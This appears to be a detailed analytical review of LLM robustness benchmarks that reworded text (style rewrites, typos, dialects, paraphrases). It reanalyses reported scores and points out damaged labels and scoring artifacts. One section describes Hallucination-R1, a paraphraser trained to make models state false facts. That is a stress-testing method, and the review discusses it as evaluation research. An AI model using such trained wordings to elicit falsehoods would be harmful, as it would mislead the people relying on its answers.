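Several of the versions that keep the praise barely test the style. The greedy biblical version changes "laced with humor" to "the lace of the skirt" but contains nothing biblical. The greedy tweet replaces "fanciful" with "fancam" and "the film" with "this film", and otherwise changes almost nothing. A model that reads ordinary reviews well should get both right, so correct answers are little evidence that it can read biblical English or tweets.

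Some of the originals printed in Wang and colleagues' own appendix look wrong. One poetic example starts from "You wo n't not like roger", which literally means the reader will like Roger. Both rewrites contain "ye won't like", so STRAP appears to have dropped a negation and reversed the opinion.

A misprint is more likely. "Won't not like" is odd wording for a critic, and both rewrites use the simpler wording. The printed original also has "perceive him", where the greedy rewrite has the more natural "recognize him". If the real review said that the reader won't like Roger, STRAP kept the negation and the gold label is still correct.

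The misspelling example is garbled too. Its "original" ends with "oddly liketh" and its "altered" version ends with "oddly likable", but a program that adds typos doesn't turn archaic English into modern English. The only obvious typo in the altered text is "anbd", so the supposed original is probably a rewrite that ended up in the wrong column.

These errors suggest that nobody carefully compared the columns in the table of examples. They may be confined to that table, and they don't show that the test used the wrong text. The same rows appear uncorrected in the later *DecodingTrust Appendices* and in the online documentation of aiXamine.

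A biblical example from the same table is harder to judge. The critic complained that the humor "did n't quite engage this adult". At p = 0.6 this became "the quench not yet engaged this adult". The complaint is still there in "not yet engaged", but the rewrite no longer mentions humor, and it also describes the film as "a pleasure to all flesh", which sounds like praise. The gold label is still the better answer.

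The printed examples are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often rewriting damages a review. They do show that some reviews lost their verdict, and not only at p = 0.6.

### How much of the drop could damage explain?

The scores limit how much damage the rewriting can have done to the reviews' opinions, at least under some simple assumptions. Suppose a model has the same accuracy, a, on the originals and on biblical rewrites that keep the original opinion. Let f be the share of rewrites that now express the opposite opinion, and u the share that express no clear opinion.

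On a flipped review, the model reads the new opinion correctly with probability a, so it matches the old gold label with probability 1 − a. On an undecidable review it guesses and is right half the time. The measured accuracy is then

(1 − f − u) · a + f · (1 − a) + u · 0.5 = a − f(2a − 1) − u(a − 0.5)

For GPT-4 on the biblical reviews at p = 0.6, a is 0.9438 and the measured accuracy is 0.8314. Flipped labels alone would explain the whole drop if f were 12.7% (about 110 reviews), and undecidable reviews alone would explain it if u were 25.3% (about 221 reviews). A flipped review lowers accuracy twice as much as an undecidable one, so a mixture of about 6% flipped and 13% undecidable would also explain the drop.

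Damage on that scale is plausible. Krishna and colleagues' raters rejected about a fifth of STRAP's greedy Shakespearean outputs as paraphrases, and many more at p = 0.9, although the original label often still fits a poor paraphrase. GPT-4's 11-point drop could therefore have occurred even if the biblical style itself did not hurt its performance.

GPT-3.5 read the same reviews, so it faced the same damage. Its accuracy on the originals was 0.8865, and 12.7% of flipped labels would cost it 0.127 × 0.773, or about 9.8 points. It lost 25.6. The other 15.8 points need another explanation. The same calculation for all eight sentence-level versions gives:

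| Version | Flipped labels that would explain GPT-4's whole drop | Or undecidable reviews | Points this would cost GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5's actual drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets, p = 0 | 4.5% | 9.0% | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| Tweets, p = 0.6 | 4.3% | 8.5% | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| Shakespeare, p = 0 | 5.9% | 11.9% | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| Shakespeare, p = 0.6 | 12.7% | 25.3% | 9.8 | 24.1 |
| Bible, p = 0 | 11.1% | 22.2% | 8.6 | 17.7 |
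| Bible, p = 0.6 | 12.7% | 25.3% | 9.8 | 25.6 |
| Romantic poetry, p = 0 | 9.4% | 18.9% | 7.3 | 20.1 |
| Romantic poetry, p = 0.6 | 9.7% | 19.4% | 7.5 | 19.4 |

In every row, damage that would account for GPT-4's entire drop leaves close to half or more of GPT-3.5's drop unexplained.

The calculation assumes that damage is equally common in easy and hard reviews, and that the models read flipped reviews as well as the originals. It also attributes all of GPT-4's drop to damage. If the style caused any of that drop, there was less damage, and something else must explain even more of GPT-3.5's drop.

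The assumption about guessing is the weakest. GPT-3.5 may have answered "neutral" or commented on the text instead of choosing a label when a review had no verdict. If the scoring program counted all such answers as wrong, the 25.3% of reviews that are undecidable would lower GPT-3.5's score by about 22.5 points, nearly its whole drop.

This is plausible. On AdvGLUE, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's rate of answers outside the permitted labels rose by more than half under attack, while GPT-4's didn't rise significantly. They don't report this rate for the style test, but their experiment with examples in the prompt offers an indirect check.

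### Eight examples in the prompt

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with eight labeled reviews from the SST-2 training set in the prompt. In one condition the examples kept their original style. In the other, STRAP had rewritten the same examples in the style of the test reviews. They ran each condition three times with different examples. These are the average accuracies, with all rewrites at p = 0.6:

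| Model and test reviews | No examples | Examples in the original style | Examples in the matching style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, original | 88.65% | 90.67% | |
| GPT-3.5, tweets | 80.96% | 83.45% | 83.45% |
| GPT-3.5, Shakespeare | 64.56% | 67.70% | 74.20% |
| GPT-3.5, Bible | 63.07% | 64.95% | 71.29% |
| GPT-3.5, Romantic poetry | 69.27% | 72.28% | 78.94% |
| GPT-4, original | 94.38% | 95.87% | |
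| GPT-4, tweets | 90.60% | 93.00% | 93.16% |
| GPT-4, Shakespeare | 83.14% | 86.77% | 87.73% |
| GPT-4, Bible | 83.14% | 83.22% | 84.63% |
| GPT-4, Romantic poetry | 85.78% | 87.96% | 89.18% |

Original-style examples show the model that a valid answer is "positive" or "negative", since each one ends in one of those labels. If GPT-3.5 had been answering "neutral" on a quarter of the biblical reviews, making it choose a label should have raised its accuracy by about 12.7 points by chance. Its accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, so invalid answers are unlikely to be the main cause of its drop, provided that the examples did stop them.

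Examples in the matching style helped GPT-3.5 much more. They added 6.5 points on Shakespeare, 6.3 on the Bible and 6.7 on poetry, compared with the same examples in their original style. Results varied by two or three points between runs, so the gain for any single style is uncertain, but the gains are consistent across the three styles. On tweets, matching the style made no difference.

If the rewriter deleted a review's verdict, examples can't restore it. The extra gain from examples is therefore the study's best evidence that GPT-3.5 had trouble with the style itself. But GPT-3.5 may not have understood the style any better with the examples. If it had been calling too many strange-sounding reviews negative, a few positive examples in the same style could have corrected that bias without improving its comprehension.

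Matching the style of the examples to the test reviews raised GPT-4's accuracy by about one point, so any style effect that examples could fix is probably small. With matching examples, GPT-4 scored 87.73% on the Shakespearean reviews, against 95.87% on the originals with examples. By the same formula, the rewriting flipped at most 8.9% of the labels or made at most 17.7% of the reviews undecidable, down from limits of 12.7% and 25.3% based on the earlier scores.

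Damage on that smaller scale explains about 7.9 of the 11.2 points that GPT-4 lost on Shakespearean reviews when given no examples, but only 6.9 of the 24.1 points that GPT-3.5 lost. The limit for the biblical reviews barely changes, from 12.7% to 12.3%, so damage could still account for GPT-4's entire drop there.

Some of the matching examples were probably damaged as well. If a tenth of STRAP's rewrites are damaged, a set of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one. An example that labels an unfavorable text "positive" misleads the model, so clean examples might have helped more. Anyone repeating this experiment should have people check the examples first, which takes little time.

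### The same sentences in aiXamine

*aiXamine* (2025) reused the sentences to test newer models. It reports 9,592 sentences, which is 872 × 11, so the total includes the originals as well as the ten altered versions. The platform gives each model an "OOD robustness" score, one of eight that make up its overall score. According to aiXamine's *OOD Robustness* page, this test is the only one behind that score, so the score measures a model's accuracy on rewritten film reviews.

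Here are the four models that aiXamine tested through their developers' services, next to the GPT-4 of 2023:

| Version | GPT-4 (2023) | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek Chat | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Grok 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misspellings and spaces | 93.81% | 92.89% | 91.97% | 93.58% | 94.50% |
| Shakespearean words | 92.66% | 90.14% | 90.25% | 91.28% | 93.58% |
| Tweets, p = 0 | 90.37% | 90.37% | 88.99% | 92.09% | 92.32% |
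| Tweets, p = 0.6 | 90.60% | 89.56% | 88.65% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| Shakespeare, p = 0 | 89.11% | 88.30% | 88.53% | 90.25% | 90.02% |
| Shakespeare, p = 0.6 | 83.14% | 82.34% | 82.00% | 84.52% | 85.21% |
| Bible, p = 0 | 84.52% | 84.29% | 85.44% | 86.47% | 85.44% |
| Bible, p = 0.6 | 83.14% | 81.31% | 80.05% | 83.60% | 83.49% |
| Romantic poetry, p = 0 | 86.01% | 84.52% | 82.80% | 86.24% | 86.35% |
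| Romantic poetry, p = 0.6 | 85.78% | 85.78% | 83.60% | 87.39% | 86.93% |
| Average | 87.91% | 86.95% | 86.23% | 88.62% | 88.86% |

The text of *aiXamine* puts Gemini and ChatGPT-4o "above 90%" overall, but its own table has them at 88.62% and 86.95%.

These scores barely reflect two years of progress in language models. Five models from four companies score within four points of one another on almost every version, and none labels more than 83.6% of the biblical reviews at p = 0.6 correctly. Damaged labels would produce this pattern, because a better model gets no credit for reading a flipped review correctly. So would a weakness that all five models share. To distinguish between these explanations, a tester could collect the reviews that every model "gets wrong" and have people label them without seeing the gold label.

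Memorization doesn't seem to have helped the newer models much, even though the altered sentences have been public since 2023 and *aiXamine* warns that models can get inflated scores on public benchmarks. The paper reports no accuracy on the original sentences, so its table doesn't show how much the rewriting lowered each model's accuracy.

The open models' scores are not comparable with these. The documentation of aiXamine describes a rule that the paper leaves out: the platform first tests a model on the originals, then gives it altered versions only of the reviews it got right. The published percentages suggest that this rule applied to the open models but not to the four above. ChatGPT-4o's scores all fit 872 reviews. Fanar-7B's score of 97.17% on misspelled text can't be a whole number out of 872, but all ten of its scores fit 778. The same arithmetic works for other open models:

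| Model | Reviews that fit its scores | Share of the 872 | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fanar-7B | 778 | 89% | 88.35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 766 | 88% | 87.61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 555 | 64% | 62.70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 546 | 63% | 66.36% |
| R1-Qwen2.5-14B | 197 | 23% | 30.51% |
| R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 91 | 10% | 14.07% |

Under this rule, each model is tested without the reviews it finds hardest. Fanar-7B appears to beat ChatGPT-4o, but Fanar-7B's average could have been anywhere from 79% to 90% if it had also answered the 94 missing reviews. The rule also counts losses but not gains, because it excludes reviews that the model first got wrong and might have got right after the rewrite.

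Despite the difference in rules, Llama 3.1 8B did better than GPT-3.5 on the biblical reviews at p = 0.6. It got 617 of its 766 reviews right, and even if it had failed all the reviews it skipped, it would have scored 71% on the full set, against GPT-3.5's 63%. Since a small open model could match the gold label that often, it is even less likely that damage to the reviews explains all of GPT-3.5's drop.

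Style probably explains little about the scores at the bottom of the table. Guessing between two labels gives about 50%, yet R1-Qwen2.5-7B apparently got only 10% of the *original* reviews right. Misreading sentiment would produce a score that low only if the model systematically gave the opposite answer. More likely, the scoring program often couldn't read its answers. The R1 models learned to reason at length before answering, and a program designed to read a one-word answer could easily miss the label.

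*aiXamine* treats these results as evidence that this kind of training severely harms OOD robustness, and uses the two Qwen2.5 models to argue that larger models aren't always more robust. But both Qwen2.5 models apparently got fewer than two-thirds of the originals right, which is very low for an easy task, so unreadable answers may have affected their scores too. Anyone relying on either claim should first count the unreadable answers and score the originals separately.

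## Results on other tasks and newer models

A critic usually expresses an opinion in several words, so a reader can miss one and still recognize the opinion, whereas a math problem may give each number only once. Results from other tasks, including some from models released in 2026, show whether the losses on film reviews are typical.

### Typos in questions that need reasoning

Misspellings cost the GPT-4 of 2023 less than a point on film reviews. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found much larger losses on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (physical common sense), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and the math problems of GSM8K. They altered one character in a tenth of the words, either replacing it with a neighbor on the keyboard or swapping it with the next one. These are average accuracies over the four tests:

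| Model | Original | Neighboring key | Swapped characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy with reasoning on than with it off. Inserting fillers such as "um" barely lowered accuracy, so longer prompts don't explain the losses. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on the original problems, 84.0% with fillers and 56.9% with swapped characters.

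Altered numbers caused most of the failures on GSM8K, which suggests that some problems no longer matched their answer keys. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, and a model that correctly solves the problem for 84 is then marked wrong. If the program altered digits as well as letters, part of the drop in math scores was not caused by unfamiliar spelling.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. In the main test, neighboring-key typos lowered Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score by 18 points. With the same model, benchmark and error rate, they lowered it by 5 points in a 500-question experiment on prompt length and by 38 points in a 100-question experiment on repairing the damage. Sampling error alone can't explain differences that large. Typos clearly lower the score, but any single figure from this study is a poor estimate of how much.

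### Persona rewrites of reading, common-sense and coding tasks

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) applied its 1,200 personas to short-answer reading questions (CoQA), multiple-choice common-sense questions (CosmosQA) and data-science coding problems (DS-1000). It tested ten open Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen models from 2024 and 2025, with 1 to 109 billion parameters.

Two language models checked whether each rewritten passage still supported the correct answers, and they agreed about 85% of the time. The researchers relied on the stricter model and used the disagreements to draw error bars. Because the filter removed different questions for different personas, they also reweighted the results by difficulty.

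The reported gaps between the best and worst quarters of the personas are 20 percentage points on reading, 11 on common sense and 28 on coding, but these figures are probably relative losses rather than points. In the paper's example, Qwen3 32B fell from 0.14 to 0.12 on reading, from 0.78 to 0.73 on common sense and from 0.18 to 0.12 on coding. Those are relative losses of 14%, 6% and 33%, but only 2, 5 and 6 points, and a model that solves 18% of coding problems can't lose 28 points.

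Many models tended to score poorly on the same personas. Fourteen personas were in the bottom quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three tasks, while chance would produce almost none. Nine of the fourteen had the attribute "less than high school-educated" and four had "elderly". The worst-scoring rewrites used simpler sentences and more hedges, and the best-scoring ones were more academic and technical.

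All ten models read the same rewrites, so a damaged passage could lower every model's score. The researchers consider their estimates conservative because adding back the rewrites on which the two checkers disagreed made the results worse about 88% of the time. But the results would also get worse if many of those rewrites were damaged. A rewrite that adds "I think" could pass the check and still make the right answer less certain.

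The low scores are evidence about how these models respond to a language model's imitation of older or less educated writers. They don't show that the models serve such people badly, since no such people wrote the text. The paper also makes this point, and describes the personas as a way to vary the writing.

The ranking of the ten models hardly changed between personas, probably because their abilities differed so much. It might change more on a leaderboard where scores are closer. In a simulation on the public DS-1000 leaderboard, changing the mix of personas moved a model as many as 19 places down or 14 places up, assuming every other model's score stayed the same.

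### Knowledge tests in six dialects

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used Multi-VALUE's grammar rules to rewrite questions from BoolQ, SciQ (science exams) and MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) in six varieties of English. They left the passages and answer options in standard English. They tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini, three small models from 2023 and 2024.

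Among questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, Singaporean English did the most damage, costing 8 to 17 points on BoolQ and 10 to 22 on MMLU. Indian English cost 6 to 13 points on BoolQ and 9 to 19 on MMLU, and African American English cost 5 to 14 and 8 to 16. This way of scoring counts losses and ignores gains. The difference is large for Singaporean English:

| Test and model | Correct answers lost | Change in overall accuracy |
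| --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ, Gemma 2B | 16.7% | −4.8 points |
| BoolQ, Mistral 7B | 11.8% | −5.6 points |
| BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini | 7.7% | −3.1 points |
| MMLU, Gemma 2B | 21.6% | 0.0 points |
| MMLU, Mistral 7B | 10.1% | −2.8 points |
| MMLU, GPT-4o-mini | 11.2% | −2.8 points |

Gemma 2B lost over a fifth of its correct answers on MMLU but correctly answered just as many questions it had first got wrong. It scored 34% in standard English, where guessing would score 25%, so many of its original correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

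The overall figures also compare different sets of questions. GPT-4o-mini's largest drop on MMLU, 6.1 points, is for Chicano English, the dialect that changes the least. The study measured that drop by comparing 6,772 altered questions with all 11,672 questions in standard English. GPT-4o-mini scored 65.4% on the altered questions and still got 95.2% of the ones it had answered correctly in standard English, so it can't have scored more than 68.7% on the same questions in standard English. The real drop is at most 3.3 points, and the rest comes from the difference in questions. This matters much less for Singaporean English, which altered nearly every question.

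Pan and colleagues also applied the grammar rules one at a time and studied three closely: "it" in place of "there", leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun, and "y'all". Where one of these rules applied, it accounted for at least 45% of the loss that the whole dialect caused. They suggest that developers could fix much of the problem by training on a few such rules.

That may be right, but the experiment has no neutral rewrite as a control. Any small edit changes some answers, as Yang, Levy and colleagues found with medical questions, and accuracy can only fall on questions that a model first got right. Comparison with a plain paraphrase of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from "y'all" itself.

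### Reworded exam questions as a check for memorization

If a model has memorized an exam, new wording should lower its score. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested this on six models from 2024 and 2025, using about 100 MMLU questions. GPT-4o paraphrased each question, then wrote another version that described the main people or things indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

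The first of these averages is probably wrong. The study's results by subject give 66.0% for the originals, although they match the results by model exactly on the indirect versions. Nearly all the published percentages are possible scores on a set of 96 questions, but the original scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini aren't, so those two scores seem to come from a different set, which would explain the discrepancy. The results by subject imply that the two models together got 69% of the originals right, while the results by model give them an average of 56%.

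With the corrected average, accuracy fell by 9.5 points on the paraphrases and 11.5 on the indirect versions, more than Reddy and Karmakar's headline figures. The correction also casts doubt on one of the study's odder results, that GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1's 29% on the originals is suspicious too, because it is barely above guessing. As with the R1 models in aiXamine, the scoring program may have failed to read many of its answers.

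The drop itself is weak evidence of memorization. Reddy and Karmakar do not describe any check of GPT-4o's rewrites, and the answer to a legal question can depend on a detail that a paraphrase loses. The indirect versions are also harder, because the model first has to work out who or what the question is about.

Scores fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each. The study links these larger drops to web searches for MMLU questions and their answers. However, the searches found more of the questions in science and math (18.1%) than in professional subjects (12.7%) or the humanities (10.3%), and math scores fell by only 5.1 points.

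Another of their experiments tested for memorization more directly. They hid one of the wrong answer options and asked each model to supply it. Five of the six models reproduced it word for word 13% to 21% of the time, which is hard to do without having seen the question, although some options are predictable from the others. Memorization is therefore plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how much it raises scores. A tester could estimate that by paraphrasing old and newly written questions in the same way. If memorization matters, scores should drop more on the old questions.

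### Paraphrases that look for errors

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a paraphraser to find wordings that make models state false facts. They started from Qwen2.5-3B and trained it in two stages:

1. They rewarded paraphrases that kept the question's meaning and differed from one another.
2. They then gave an additional reward when a paraphrase made a second copy of Qwen2.5-3B answer wrongly, using questions that it had answered correctly in the original wording.

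DeepSeek-V3 judged both the meaning and the answers. The result is a search-guided alteration, with most of the searching done during training. Other models then received the paraphraser's output without any further search against them. The first figure in each cell is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong with one paraphrase, and the second is the share that became wrong with at least one of five:

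| Model | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% / 86.7% | 37.6% / 82.2% | 48.0% / 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.8% / 71.1% | 36.5% / 80.9% | 55.1% / 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% / 50.3% | 49.8% / 65.4% | 41.9% / 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% / 26.0% | 8.3% / 17.6% | 6.2% / 14.6% |

GPT-5, from 2025, did far better than the others, perhaps partly because the paraphraser was trained against a weak model, whose mistakes a strong model doesn't share. A smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter version of the paraphraser raised the one-paraphrase error rate on TruthfulQA to 29% for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.5% for GPT-5. Switching to the 3-billion-parameter version nearly doubled Llama's rate but added less than two percentage points to GPT-5's.

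The remaining GPT-5 errors need a human check. A failure counted only if DeepSeek-V3 classified the meaning as unchanged, but the paraphraser was trained on DeepSeek-V3's verdicts, so it may have learned to make changes that DeepSeek-V3 misses. On TruthfulQA, the 6.2% is only 40 questions, which one person could read in an afternoon. Some of the errors may also be ordinary variation between repeated answers.

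In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) generated so many versions of each problem that errors were likely even without a paraphraser trained to cause them. They took 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and a set of hard math problems, and made an average of 20 approved versions of each problem by changing its wording, names, tone or structure. Eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters answered these versions.

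Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems, but answered every version correctly for only 38.2% of the problems. An independent error rate of about 4% per version would be enough to produce the lower figure. Some versions also changed more than style. One turned a single question about the thickness of four books into a series of questions, and Phi-4 replied that it lacked the information to answer.

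Thakur and colleagues conclude that strong models lose more from rephrasing than they gain, while weak models often gain more than they lose. This pattern arises largely because a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points but can lose up to 93.4, so it is weak evidence of how strong models handle language.

Language models generated, checked and scored everything, and the paper reports no comparison with human judgment. When other models filled those roles, the average share of problems with a loss fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%, but the order of the tested models, from most to least fragile, stayed almost the same. This ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the effect.

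### A study that found no reliable change

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, asked models to choose between helping a person or animal who was at little risk and saving an object that was about to be damaged. In one example, a dog in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolor are out in the rain. The researchers measured how often models put the dog first, then checked whether that rate depended on the wording.

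Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrased each of the 285 questions once, with instructions to keep every fact and both choices in the same order. Two other models had to approve the meaning, the constraints and the English, and confirm that the wording had changed substantially. They passed 262 paraphrases, and the researchers found no changes of meaning in the 50 they read. Four models from 2026 then answered each paraphrase four times:

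| Model | Chose the person or animal, original | Paraphrase | Change (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

All four intervals include zero, as do those for a second measure, the share of questions on which a model chose the person or animal at least once in four tries. The checks were more careful than in most of the other studies here, which may partly explain the small effect. The paraphrases were also in plain English, so they are closer to a neutral rewrite than to a test of style.

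The intervals are wide because the 262 questions come from only 34 basic situations, and the result for Jev is compatible with a drop of more than 20 points. The study also measured a preference, with no gold label. It compared only overall rates, so it could have missed individual choices that changed in opposite directions, as answers did in Faghih and colleagues' paraphrase tests.

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope images of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions changed 8% to 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy.

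### Replacing words compared with rewriting sentences

Few studies apply both word substitution and style rewriting to the same items. Zolfaghari (2026) does so in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. He trained two versions of each of five small models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, then trained linear probes to identify the version from a model's internal activations. On the original TruthfulQA questions, the probes distinguished the versions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997.

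Zolfaghari then tested the probes on 106 questions reworded in three ways. These are the AUROC scores for four of the models, where guessing would score 0.5:

| Model | Words replaced | Sentence restructured | Translated and back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.587 | 0.593 | 0.579 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.552 | 0.554 | 0.548 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.529 | 0.530 | 0.524 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.553 | 0.562 | 0.544 |

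These results are hard to believe. They imply that replacing a few words harmed the probes as much as restructuring the whole sentence, and that either change made the probes nearly useless. Yet the probes for the first three models had scored at least 0.99 on MMLU, whose questions differ from TruthfulQA's far more than a paraphrase does.

A more likely cause is a change in the models. Zolfaghari warns that the models in the paraphrase test may have been trained with different settings from those in the main test, because the original computing environment was lost. A probe fitted to one set of models could fail on another even if the wording stayed the same. Running the 106 questions in their original wording through the paraphrase-test models would show whether the models or the wording caused the failure. Without that test, the study can't show whether word changes or sentence changes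 matter more.

On Wang and colleagues' film reviews, GPT-4 lost more accuracy with the cautious Shakespearean sentence rewrites than with the Shakespearean word list, though the sentence rewriter probably damaged more reviews.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that shuffling the order of the premises in logic puzzles changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting the premises as well lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. But the rewriting reverses some statements about which things are in front of or behind others, so "The cup is in front of the vase" becomes "the vase is behind the cup". The meaning is the same, but the model needs an extra step, so the loss may reflect harder reasoning more than unfamiliar wording.

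### Do manufactured tests predict failure on natural text?

The most direct test would rank the same models on manufactured text and on text people wrote in the same style, then compare the rankings. None of these studies does this, so their evidence is indirect.

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, collected 101 pairings of training and test data from papers published between 2020 and 2022. They used these pairings to train and test 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. In 14 of the pairings with a natural shift, at least one model scored over 90% on familiar data and lost no more than three points on the new data.

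Models trained on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, did well on new genres and on a similar dataset called SNLI. But on ANLI, which people wrote specifically to fool models, the best accuracy in the hardest round was 49.6%. So failure on a deliberately hard set doesn't imply failure on a new genre, though this is only a loose comparison because ANLI is not a style rewrite. Sentiment classifiers did well on both natural shifts and deliberately hard sets.

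Search-guided tests are even harder to use as predictions because they often change the correct answer. Gupta and colleagues asked GPT-4 to relabel sentences from five word- and character-level attacks. On MNLI, three of the attacks had changed the correct label about 40% of the time, and a fourth, BAE, even more often. On news topics, the rates were 11% to 32%. GPT-4 was wrong on an estimated 10% to 20% of these items, so the figures are rough. The tasks probably differ because one word can decide whether a sentence follows from another, while a news story has many clues to its topic.

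Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, compared models' scores on two attack benchmarks, one of them AdvGLUE++, with their scores on product reviews and medical cases. They found no correlation for Llama 2 7B, a negative one for Llama 2 13B and a positive one for Mixtral 8x7B. These results are very weak evidence about whether scores on the attack benchmarks predict the others. Each benchmark contributed only three or four scores to a correlation, all from the same model with and without two methods for cleaning up the input. The correlations therefore show whether a method that helps on one benchmark also helps on another.

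The evidence suggests that artificial dialect tests may understate how much performance models lose. Pan and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues (2025), who found larger losses on African American English written by people than on Multi-VALUE's version. People's writing also differs in vocabulary and spelling, which Multi-VALUE's grammar rules don't change.

Rule-based rewriting can make dialect too weak or too strong, depending on the rules and the source text. *DialectLLM* (2026) criticizes such rewriting for often exaggerating dialect features. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) had the opposite problem with regional dialects. Its rules came from recorded conversation, but it applied them to formal prose written by a language model, where opportunities to apply them arose only 22% to 62% as often as in real speech. In a small trial, asking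 the language model for colloquial sentences raised the average from 39% to 80%. Applying every rule at every opportunity still produced too few dialect features, because the list of rules was too short.

Artificial text can resemble natural dialect in one respect but not in others. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) found that artificial spelling changes broke words into tokens much as real dialect spellings do. They are therefore reasonable for testing how a model handles unusual tokens, but the finding does not extend to dialect grammar. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) similarly warns that its imitation of second-language English is not meant to reproduce how learners write.

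### The leading models of late 2026

A search in early December 2026 found no results from tests of this kind for GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. GPT-5.4 is the newest model from a leading American lab in any of these rewording tests, and it was tested only on typos and fillers. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 on their original questions, but left both out of the paraphrase comparison.

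GPT-5's low error rates on trained paraphrases suggest that newer models handle rewording better. However, GPT-5.4's losses on typos suggest that unusual spelling can still hurt performance. Neither result shows how current models would perform on a whole sentence in an unfamiliar style.
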